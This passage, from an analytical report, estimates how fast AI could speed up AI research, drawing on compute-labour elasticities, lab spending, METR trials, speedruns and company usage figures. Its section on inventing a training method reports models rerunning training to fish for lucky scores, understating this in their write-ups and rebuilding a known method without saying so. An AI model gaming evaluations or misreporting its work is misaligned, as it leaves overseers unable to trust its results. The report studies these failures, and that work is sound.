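| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | Yes |
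| Better division of compute between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6-fold | No |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by contrast, attributes a sevenfold gain to the transformer, about a fifth of all progress. The reconstructed total is equivalent to a 2.1-fold gain each year, and the 22,000-fold estimate is still 6.5 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, or many small improvements they did not test, could explain the difference.

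On this account, much of the progress that looks like a steady stream of new ideas came from using a few ideas at ever larger scale. The measured rate of progress then depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers of the latest type gains about 63% in efficiency a year relative to LSTMs, but makes no progress relative to ordinary transformers, over which its advantage stays at twofold. For someone training a small model, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware under Moore's law.

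If compute stopped growing, the existing scale-dependent ideas would bring no further gains. The 2.6-fold gain that does not depend on scale is about 9% a year. Dividing that by the growth in laboratory staff gives an r of only about 0.1.

That figure is probably too low for a laboratory with fixed compute. A laboratory with 2023's chips and no prospect of more would have had the full 352-fold gain as soon as it invented the transformer. Returns on fixed compute therefore depend on how often researchers find such ideas. The reconstruction contains only two in eleven years, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress comes in rare jumps. Such ideas may also be hard to recognise without large experiments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency in a small training run and multiplies it by 1,000 in a run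 ten billion times as large.

The experiments make a good case that scale matters, but they do not measure precisely how much. Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence for scale dependence conclusive. Ho finds it suggestive but objects that the study extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold instead of 3,360-fold, although the scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning. Ho adds that models improved during the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily.

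The main reply, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that growing compute steered research towards large-scale methods, an example of what economists call directed technical change. Laboratories with less compute could not have tested such methods. If the argument is right, the record understates what researchers could achieve on fixed compute.

The reply weakens any forecast based on the 9% figure, but it does not show that large gains at a fixed scale exist. Ho suspects that such gains are hard to find, since otherwise someone would have found them already. University researchers, who have little compute, have long had a reason to look for them. But Gundlach and colleagues tested mainstream improvements rather than methods designed for small budgets, so the slow progress they found at small scale is only weak evidence against the reply.

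### From efficiency to capability

Scale dependence also complicates the link between better algorithms and more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this link by comparing models' training compute with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, so doubling compute adds about 4.5 points and a tenfold increase adds about 15. The 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 therefore corresponds to a nearly twelvefold increase in compute. The relationship has been close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude, but there is little data on training compute since 2024.

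To apply this slope to algorithms, Cunningham and colleagues assume that capability depends only on the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, $A \times T$. Doubling efficiency then has the same effect as doubling compute, so the slope is 6.5 for both. With capability defined as the exponential of the score, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by about 6.5 per cent.

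The two slopes can differ if the benefit of an algorithm depends on scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability depends on $\min(A, T) \times T$, where $A$ is the level of algorithms and $T$ is compute. Once $A$ exceeds $T$, the expression equals $T^2$. More compute then still raises capability, and a comparison across models would show a steep slope, but better algorithms would add nothing until compute caught up.

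## What spending and wages reveal about compute and labour

Research staff and compute grew together, while compute became far cheaper relative to wages. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu use this change in relative prices to estimate σ, which determines whether a fixed stock of chips would hold back a growing AI workforce.

### How companies responded to cheaper compute

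The data run to 2024 and begin in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese company DeepSeek. That makes fewer than 30 observations. For each company and year, Whitfill and Wu estimated the headcount, the average wage and the rental price of the chips the company was probably using. They assume that each company chose the cheapest combination of labour $L$ and experimental compute $E$ for the amount of research it wanted. With a wage of $w$ and a compute price of $p$, σ is then the slope in

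$$\log\frac{E}{L} = \sigma\log\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}.$$

The first estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value, if the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company buys six times as much compute per employee, and its spending on compute triples relative to its spending on wages. Because spending shifts towards compute as it gets cheaper, this estimate implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

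The second version of the model counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that a useful experiment needs a fixed fraction of the compute used to train the company's main models. Training compute grew faster than its price fell, so these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that extra staff could not replace them. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

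The same purchases can support both answers. For example, at a hypothetical company, wages stay the same, the price of compute halves, spending on experimental compute per employee triples, and the largest training run grows eightfold.

| | Useful experiments stay the same size | Useful experiments grow with the largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one experiment | Halves | Quadruples |
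| Experiments per employee | 6 times as many | 0.75 times as many |
| Implied σ | 2.6 | 0.2 |

In the first case, the company bought much more of something that got cheaper. In the second, it barely cut back on something that became four times as expensive.

The effect of cheaper chips and extra researchers therefore depends on how large an experiment has to be. If an afternoon's run on a small model can show whether a new optimiser will improve next year's model, cheaper chips lower the cost of finding out. If only a run close to full size can show it, the cost rises with each larger generation of models, and extra researchers just have to wait for chips.

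Even if the truth lies in between, σ might not. If the invented company's experiments had to double in size, each would cost the same as before, and no value of σ could explain why the company tripled its spending on them. Something other than prices must then have led it to favour compute, such as the discovery that larger models work better. The model leaves out such changes, so fitting it to the data attributes their effects to prices.

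### Why the estimates are inconclusive

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and a different way of calculating compute prices. The table gives σ, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
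| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

They describe these results as qualitatively similar, which is true of the second column but overstates the similarity of the first. Adjusting compute prices brings σ slightly below one, making compute and labour weak complements. The estimate from 2020 onwards is above one but too imprecise to rule out a value below one.

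The data on experimental compute are the weakest. Companies rarely publish them, so Whitfill and Wu assume that experimental compute was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the true fraction was not one third but stayed the same over time, the error would affect only the constant in the equation. If the fraction changed, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially sensitive to such changes because, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, assuming a constant fraction in effect fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the two inputs the estimate concerns.

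The raw-compute model's estimate changes a great deal when Whitfill and Wu add training compute to the equation. It should not change if the model is right, so they take this as one sign that the model is misspecified. The test is weaker than it looks because they calculate experimental compute from training compute. Any error in the training figures therefore enters both sides of the equation and could shift the estimate even if the raw-compute model were right.

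The wage data have gaps too. Financial statements cover most years for DeepMind but only 2016 to 2018 for OpenAI, so many of the other figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. Headcounts include staff who do no research. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, partly because it is still unclear whether larger training runs require larger experiments.

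### Cost shares as elasticities

Spending data can also reveal elasticities without any history of prices. A company that wants the most research for its money should get the same benefit from the last dollar it spends on each input. Otherwise it could do more research by moving a dollar from one input to another. If research effort $R$ depends on inputs $X_i$ with prices $p_i$, this means that

$$p_i = \mu\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial X_i}$$

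for every input, with the same constant μ. Multiplying both sides by $X_i$ gives the company's spending on that input:

$$p_i X_i = \mu\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial X_i}X_i = \mu R\,\varepsilon_{R,X_i}.$$

Since μ and $R$ are the same for every input, spending on each input is proportional to its elasticity. If doubling all inputs doubles $R$, the elasticities add up to one, and each equals the input's share of total spending. Cunningham and colleagues point out that assuming this doubling loses no generality, because research effort is only an index and any diminishing returns can go into the next step, from research effort to better algorithms.

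Suppose a laboratory spends $40 million on staff and $60 million on experiments, and 1 per cent more of either raises research effort by 0.5 per cent. The extra staff cost $0.4 million and the extra experiments $0.6 million, so the laboratory should move money towards staff until each input's elasticity matches its share of spending. Those shares describe only the current mix of inputs, so predicting how the elasticities would change if AI labour became abundant still requires the elasticity of substitution, σ.

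### How laboratories divide their money

The best-known spending figures are for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI used press reports of investor documents to estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development. It also estimated the cost of the final training runs behind the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, for example, it multiplied the probable number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly rental price. The final runs together came to only about a tenth of the $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

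Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, later published their research compute spending when they went public. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share spent on final training runs at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai. MiniMax's figure falls to about 12 per cent without its video models. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so their share of the calculations would be smaller than their share of the spending.

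Another Epoch AI analysis sets compute against staff costs, in millions of dollars.

| Company and period | Research compute | Compute for customers | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 2,900 (staff and other together) | |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 142 | 38 | 48 | 86 |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 183 | 9 | 72 | 48 |

Excluding the cost of serving customers and other costs, compute accounts for 75 per cent of the remaining spending at MiniMax and 72 per cent at Z.ai. At Anthropic the share is at least 59 per cent, which assumes that staff account for the whole $2.9 billion. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of projections made near the end of the year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

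The cost-share result implies that 1 per cent more staff would raise research effort by roughly 0.25 to 0.4 per cent, and 1 per cent more compute would raise it by 0.6 to 0.75 per cent. The elasticity for researchers is probably somewhat lower, because the staff costs include salespeople and managers.

The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year* reports that OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025. Neither this figure nor the previous ones separate experiments from the inference compute that AI agents use to do research.

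The announcement of OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) says that coding inference's share of research compute grew 100-fold in six months, but does not give the share itself. It cannot have started above 1 per cent, but it could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent, with very different consequences for the feedback loop. Agents' use of tokens, the units of text that models read and write, grew only about 22-fold. Each token may have taken more compute, or the two figures may cover different groups of staff. OpenAI adds that these numbers do not by themselves measure research progress.

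Coding-agent use at OpenAI continued to grow after July. In an OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026), the daily value of the median researcher's use rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and about $600 by late August. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the value of use by OpenAI's researchers, measured at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled roughly every month.

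At $600 a day, a researcher would use about $150,000 worth of inference in a working year. If that researcher's pay and overheads cost $1 million and their experiments cost $2 million, inference would be about 5 per cent of research spending. Those two figures are assumptions that roughly match the split between staff and compute in the company accounts. OpenAI's true share could be several times higher or lower, especially if a few heavy users account for most of the spending.

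### From the inference share to the feedback loop

The inference share offers an indirect way to estimate how strongly research effort responds to AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues write the effective amount of AI labour as

$$N = K C^{\gamma},$$

where $K$ is inference compute, $C$ is capability and γ is the value of a better model relative to more copies. If capability rises by 1 per cent, the laboratory gains as much as it would from γ per cent more copies of the old model. By the cost-share result, 1 per cent more AI labour raises research effort by $S_K$ per cent, where $S_K$ is the inference share of research spending. Multiplying the two gives

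$$\varepsilon_{R,C} = \gamma S_K.$$

Cunningham and colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, with capability defined as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index. One more point on the index is then equivalent to 16 to 35 per cent more copies. Ten times the training compute adds about 15 points, which is equivalent to roughly 10 to 90 times as many copies. The range for γ is shaky because it combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

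Multiplying the result by 6.5, the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency, gives the table's figure for how much research effort rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent.

| Inference share of research spending | Response of research effort to capability | Response of research effort to efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0015–0.003 | 0.01–0.02 |
| 5% | 0.0075–0.015 | 0.05–0.10 |
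| 20% | 0.03–0.06 | 0.20–0.39 |
| 50% | 0.075–0.15 | 0.49–0.98 |

In the basic model, research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, so the value in the last column would be one. On these numbers, the value for a laboratory that spends 5 per cent of its research budget on inference is far below one. If the return to research, r, were 1.5, the loop would accelerate by itself only if the inference share exceeded about a third at the higher value of γ, or about two thirds at the lower one.

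The share could rise quickly. If inference started at 5 per cent and doubled every month while other spending stayed the same, its share would pass a third in under four months. But the recent doublings may not continue. Willison's best guess is that the jump in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

Laboratories now spend a larger share of their budgets on AI work, even though a given amount of it has become much cheaper. This is what one would expect if AI labour can replace other inputs, but it is weak evidence about σ, because models also learned to do tasks they previously could not do, and that would raise the share even if σ were low. The formula for $N$ does not capture these new abilities because it treats a better model as equivalent to more copies of a worse one.

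### When cost shares mislead

Cost shares equal elasticities only if companies spend their money well. Cunningham and colleagues argue that even when companies don't, the shares still reflect what they believe each input contributes. Those beliefs are useful evidence, but they could easily be wrong because nobody has much experience of running a laboratory full of AI agents.

Researchers who can use agents without a budget may keep starting runs long after the compute would be more useful elsewhere. Suppose inference takes 10 per cent of spending, but the last dollar spent on it achieves half as much as the last dollar spent on anything else. Its elasticity is then about 0.05, so using the spending share of 0.1 makes the estimated feedback twice as strong as it should be. The share understates the feedback if a laboratory rations its researchers' inference to serve paying customers.

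Fast-moving prices cause a separate problem. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That was about half of the nearly $10 billion that Epoch AI says the company spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter, for research and customers combined. Short-term compute costs Anthropic far more than compute under its multi-year contracts, and the company plans to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

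Suppose a laboratory pays its staff $2 billion and rents chips that would cost $2 billion under long contracts or $4 billion at short notice. If it rents half the chips each way, it pays $3 billion for them, and compute makes up 60 per cent of its combined spending on chips and staff. The same chips and staff would give a compute share of 50 per cent if all the chips were on long contracts, and 67 per cent if all were rented at short notice. The cost-share result requires the price of the last unit bought, so if that is the short-notice price, the right share is 67 per cent rather than the 60 per cent in the accounts.

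Changing prices also make it hard to infer the growth of research effort from spending. In principle, one subtracts the growth rate of input prices from that of spending, but Cunningham and colleagues note that no existing price index suits AI research, where compute gets cheaper quickly and wages do not.

Companies also need time to respond to new prices, because hiring takes months and data centres take longer. Whitfill and Wu compare each year's prices with the same year's staff and compute, so these delays can distort their estimate of σ. If the true σ were 1.6 but a company had made only half its adjustment to a sudden price change by the end of the year, that year's data would give an estimate of 0.8.

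## Controlled tests of AI on research work

Spending shows what laboratories believe AI labour is worth. Controlled tests can show whether they are right by comparing similar work done with and without AI. METR has run two such randomised trials with programmers, but it doubts the results of the second, largely because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

### Programmers with and without AI

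The first trial ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they meant to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI.

The second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

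| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Speed relative to working without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| The ten who returned, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| New recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Neither of the later estimates rules out zero effect, and METR thinks both probably understate how much AI helps. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Among participants, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

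Randomisation makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI shortens eight of them by 5 per cent and the other two by 80 per cent. With AI, the ten tasks together take 80 hours instead of 100, a saving of 20 per cent. If the developer does not submit the two tasks that AI shortens most, the trial will show a saving of only 5 per cent.

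There were smaller problems too. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. Others ran agents in the background while doing something else and could not say how long each task had taken.

The trials measure only the part of the elasticity of research effort to AI capability that comes through human labour. The earlier cost shares imply that 1 per cent more staff labour raises research effort by 0.25 to 0.4 per cent. A 1.22-fold speed-up would raise research effort by only 5 to 8 per cent, even if it applied to everything the staff do.

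Turning this into an elasticity also requires the change in capability. The speed ratio rose from 0.84 to 1.22 between the two trials, or 1.45-fold. If the models gained ten points on the Epoch Capabilities Index over the same period (an assumed figure), the elasticity of research effort to capability would be between 0.009 and 0.015. That is close to the range calculated earlier for a laboratory that spends 5 per cent of its research budget on inference. The agreement is weak support at best, because the rise in the speed ratio comes from comparing ten returning developers with the whole original group, and the intervals are wide.

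Open-source developers also don't have to wait for experiments to finish on scarce chips, as laboratory researchers often do. And the trials are out of date. METR believed that developers were getting more out of AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, and much stronger models have come out since. The 2025 trial that measured a slowdown is now mostly useful as a warning about self-reported uplift, because METR found that developers' own estimates could be quite unreliable.

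### What a dollar buys from agents and from people

Agents can also work alone, so another approach is to give an agent and a human the same budget and compare their progress. METR (2026) defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the two do equally well. The agent does better than the human only on budgets smaller than this.

METR measured this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. Contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in April 2026. Two prolific contestants told METR that six of their improvements, totalling 9.8 per cent, had taken them about 142 hours. METR combined this with a language model's estimates for the other entries and arrived at 16 hours per 1 per cent improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

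Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, with 32 chips for experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran their solutions. People would have gained about 4 per cent for $10,000.

The horizons were zero for the two oldest models and between $600 and $3,300 for the other four. At METR's assumed wage, $3,300 is 22 hours of human work. The figures depend heavily on what it costs to have humans make an improvement, which METR could estimate only roughly.

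| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Changing the assumed cost tenfold changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest cost the two models' ranking reverses. The efficiency gain is a more robust result than the horizon, but not all of it would be useful in practice. The speedrun's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted changes worth about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's.

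These curves are evidence of how much research effort rises when a laboratory buys more inference for agents that work alone. On this problem, spending beyond the first few thousand dollars added little. METR's set-up may have understated the agents' ability, since experiments took 70 to 90 per cent of the money in most runs and the agents probably wasted much of it. The contestants had mostly tested their ideas on a single chip, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". But METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have raised the agents' maximum gain.

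For the human contestants, the cost of a 1 per cent improvement stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's equation, a constant cost over one doubling of efficiency means that $2^{\beta}$ is about 1. The rate at which ideas get harder to find, β, is then about zero, and the return to research, r = λ/β, would be enormous. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. In the contest's early months, a 1 per cent improvement cost only about $200, because contestants were importing techniques that others had already paid to develop. Returns measured inside one small project can therefore differ greatly from those in the field as a whole.

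Solutions to a laboratory's problems are often harder to check. A speedrun entry trains in under two minutes, and needs several runs because the results are noisy, but testing a pretraining method at full scale can cost millions of dollars. The horizon also leaves out people working with agents, who might do better than either alone.

Newer models have probably surpassed these results. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a similar contest with an image classifier, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule, but Claude Fable introduced new ideas. The company Prime Intellect tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a version of the NanoGPT contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. The winning changes refined the optimiser but introduced no fundamentally new method.

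### Why a second run adds so little

If $1,000 buys more progress from an agent than from a person, a laboratory might expect to double the gain by running the agent twice. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why it can't. As described earlier, the agent in their model can pick only the low apples, meaning the easier improvements. Let $h$ be the share of apples within the agent's reach, $x_A$ and $x_H$ the money spent on agents and people, and $q$ and $p$ the rates at which that money finds apples. Then

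$$\text{share left} = h\,e^{-p x_H - q x_A} + (1-h)\,e^{-p x_H}.$$

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose the agent can reach 30 per cent of the possible improvements and finds those ten times as fast per dollar as people do ($q = 1$ and $p = 0.1$ per thousand dollars).

| Money spent | Improvements found by the agent alone | Improvements found by people alone |
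|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $3,400 | 29% | 29% |
| $6,800 | 30% | 49% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is about $3,400. Spending a second $3,400 on the agent adds one percentage point, while spending it on people adds another 20. At $1,000, a 1 per cent larger budget lets the agent find 0.58 per cent more. This elasticity falls to 0.12 at the horizon and below 0.01 at twice the horizon. Cunningham and Shetty note that human effort can have a constant elasticity in the same setting, so applying the historical return on human research to AI agents may be far too optimistic.

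The best plan is to use the agent until its next dollar finds no more than a human's would, and then switch. Here that happens after

$$\bar{x}_A = \frac{1}{q}\ln\frac{h(q-p)}{(1-h)p} \approx 1.35,$$

or $1,350. By then the agent has found 22 per cent of the improvements, which would have cost about $2,510 in human labour. The agent has saved the laboratory about $1,160, much less than its horizon of $3,400 might suggest.

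After the switch, people continue improving efficiency at their old proportional rate. Each new agent therefore causes a one-time jump in efficiency, whereas in models where AI multiplies researchers' productivity, it permanently speeds up progress. Frequent releases could make a series of jumps look smooth. The improvements an agent finds may also extend the next agent's reach. Cunningham and Shetty show that progress is then self-sustaining if an extra unit of reach exposes enough new improvements to raise the next agent's reach by more than one unit. This depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the current reach. If there are too few, the process could stall even if there were many more further out.

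The model fits several facts about the speedrun. By METR's count, contestants had credited four records to AI agents by April 2026. Two of these brought gains of about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for Muon, an optimiser that people invented for the contest and that other developers have since widely adopted. METR's starting record already contained some of the agents' earlier work, which in this model would leave fewer low apples and shorten the measured horizon. (Starting from a much older record caused the opposite problem, because the models remembered later improvements and simply applied them.)

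This model does not fit the results perfectly. The newer AI systems' gains kept rising by roughly the same amount with every doubling of spending, well into the thousands of dollars, instead of leveling off at a hard limit. The model also leaves out the new easy improvements that a human discovery can create. If those are common, laboratories should alternate between people and agents, and agents will be worth more than one would estimate from their solo runs.

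### Inventing a training method

Speedruns reward many small changes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether agents could come up with a single large one. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better method for the later stages of training. It compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the researchers' paper or had internet access, and each could use 3,000 hours of chip time.

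GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it slowed training. When training times were similar, it achieved 15 per cent. The model seems to have copied earlier methods instead of inventing one. Epoch AI's figure for Fable 5 is 2 per cent, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would lift their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

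This test is evidence about the share of research tasks that AI can do, and therefore about how much human labour limits the feedback loop. The 15 per cent doesn't measure that share directly, because an agent could do nine tenths of the work on a project and still achieve none of the gain if it never had the central idea. The inflated write-ups also add to the need for human labour, because people have to check everything an agent reports, which takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

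The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because Epoch AI picked a human method that was already known to work, and nobody knows how many other researchers tried something similar and failed. A human team with the same 3,000 hours of chip time and no hint of the answer might well have scored below 100 per cent, perhaps far below. The test also covered only one method, which is a small sample of what a laboratory does, and it did not allow researchers to contribute ideas to the agent's work, as they can in a laboratory.

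Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did better, but their training data probably included the paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the published gain. Fable 5 also fell short of it when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper, so having the right idea was not the only difficulty. These runs can't show whether newer models have become more inventive. A fair retest would need a method they have not seen.

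### Answering open research questions

The speedrun and Epoch AI's test both had a score to maximise, but much research has none, and an agent may first need to decide what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the research questions of two papers that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model for tabular data could detect that its inputs had changed. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of inference and additional chip time to write a conference paper on each. The original authors then reviewed the results.

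They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and nearly every technical fault. This surprised the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand, since nine of eleven had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

The agents went wrong in their research decisions. They started with ambitious hypotheses much like the original authors', then dropped them after small, weak experiments. In the personas project, the agent had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five hours. Automated reviewers, including a copy of the agent's own model, pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

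Both agents finished with over half of their budget unused, so more inference would not have helped much. For this kind of work, the elasticity of research output to extra AI labour was close to zero. In Tadepalli's terms, the agents were limited by capability rather than efficiency.

An agent whose paper is rejected could still be useful to a laboratory. If engineering makes up half the tasks in a research project and σ is 0.5, then by the earlier formula, unlimited AI engineering could raise research effort up to fourfold while people made all the decisions that these agents got wrong. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI can replace a researcher for a week, which is much harder than speeding one up.

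Kirgis and colleagues used a small sample, and their reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the same questions. This could have made the reviewers harsher, but the scores were low enough to leave little doubt about the verdict. A more serious uncertainty, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, is how much of a leading laboratory's progress depends on open-ended research. If most of it comes from improving well-defined scores, the speedrun results are a better guide.

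A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, ran into nearly all the same problems. It managed its budget differently but no better, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with about 100 hours left, as R&D World reports. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Fable 5 and Opus 5 next. Results from other work suggest that the gap has not closed. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

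### Who makes the research decisions

Anthropic describes its own research differently. According to The Decoder, the company said in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major shifts in approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction.

This could be true even if Claude's judgement is as poor as the agents' was in the two rejected papers. In a project with 200 decisions about direction, people might make ten, or 5 per cent. If those ten include which question to study and when to abandon a failing approach, they may determine most of the project's value. A count of decisions does not measure how much those ten limit the rest.

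The percentage also measures who makes the decisions, not whose decisions are better. It could grow simply because researchers had become busier or more willing to let Claude choose. To estimate the elasticity of research effort to capability, Anthropic would need to give Claude and its researchers the same evidence at the same point in a project, follow up both choices, and repeat this with successive models. If newer models' choices led to better results, that would be direct evidence that the human limit was rising.

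## Company figures and staff surveys

Anthropic's count of decisions is one of many figures that laboratories publish about their own use of AI. Tadepalli notes that each leading developer reports different statistics and that researchers have no agreed measure of how far AI has automated research. Most of the public figures come from Anthropic.

### What the figures count

The best-known staff survey appears in the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic asked technical staff how much the model raised their productivity compared with having no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about a fourfold increase. In its June article, Anthropic adds that it polled 130 people on its research teams in March and asked about the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. It expects that the true uplift was somewhat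 lower.

Anthropic's survey for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a median of two, but only 16 people took part. An even earlier system card reported a median of two and a mean above three among heavy users, according to a LessWrong post by wunan. Anthropic surveyed different groups each time, so the results are not directly comparable.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. To measure speed, it asked how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. It asked about value in three ways, one of which was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would need to hire as a replacement. The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may lean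 towards people with strong views on AI.

Anthropic also counts the lines of code that staff merge into its codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, the daily number per person was eight times its 2024 level. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged in May, and company leaders put the share at 90 per cent or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), citing a securities filing, reports much higher figures for the third quarter.

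The newest measure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. The company had its own models rate how much of its AI research and development Claude led, under human supervision.

| Figure | Who or what it covers | Unit | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff poll | 130 people on research teams | Output with AI, relative to output without it | About 4 in March 2026 |
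| METR survey | 349 technical workers | Value of work with AI, relative to value without it | 1.3 in March 2025 (from memory), 2 in March 2026, 2.5 forecast for March 2027 |
| Merged code | Anyone at Anthropic who contributed code in the past 12 months | Lines per person per day, relative to 2021–2024 | 2.5 in late 2025, then 5.8, 8 and over 45 in the first three quarters of 2026 |
| Code by Claude | Anthropic's merged code | Share of lines | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026, over 90% in September |
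| AI-led research | Anthropic's AI research and development | Share of work that Claude led | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |

### Why none of these is an elasticity

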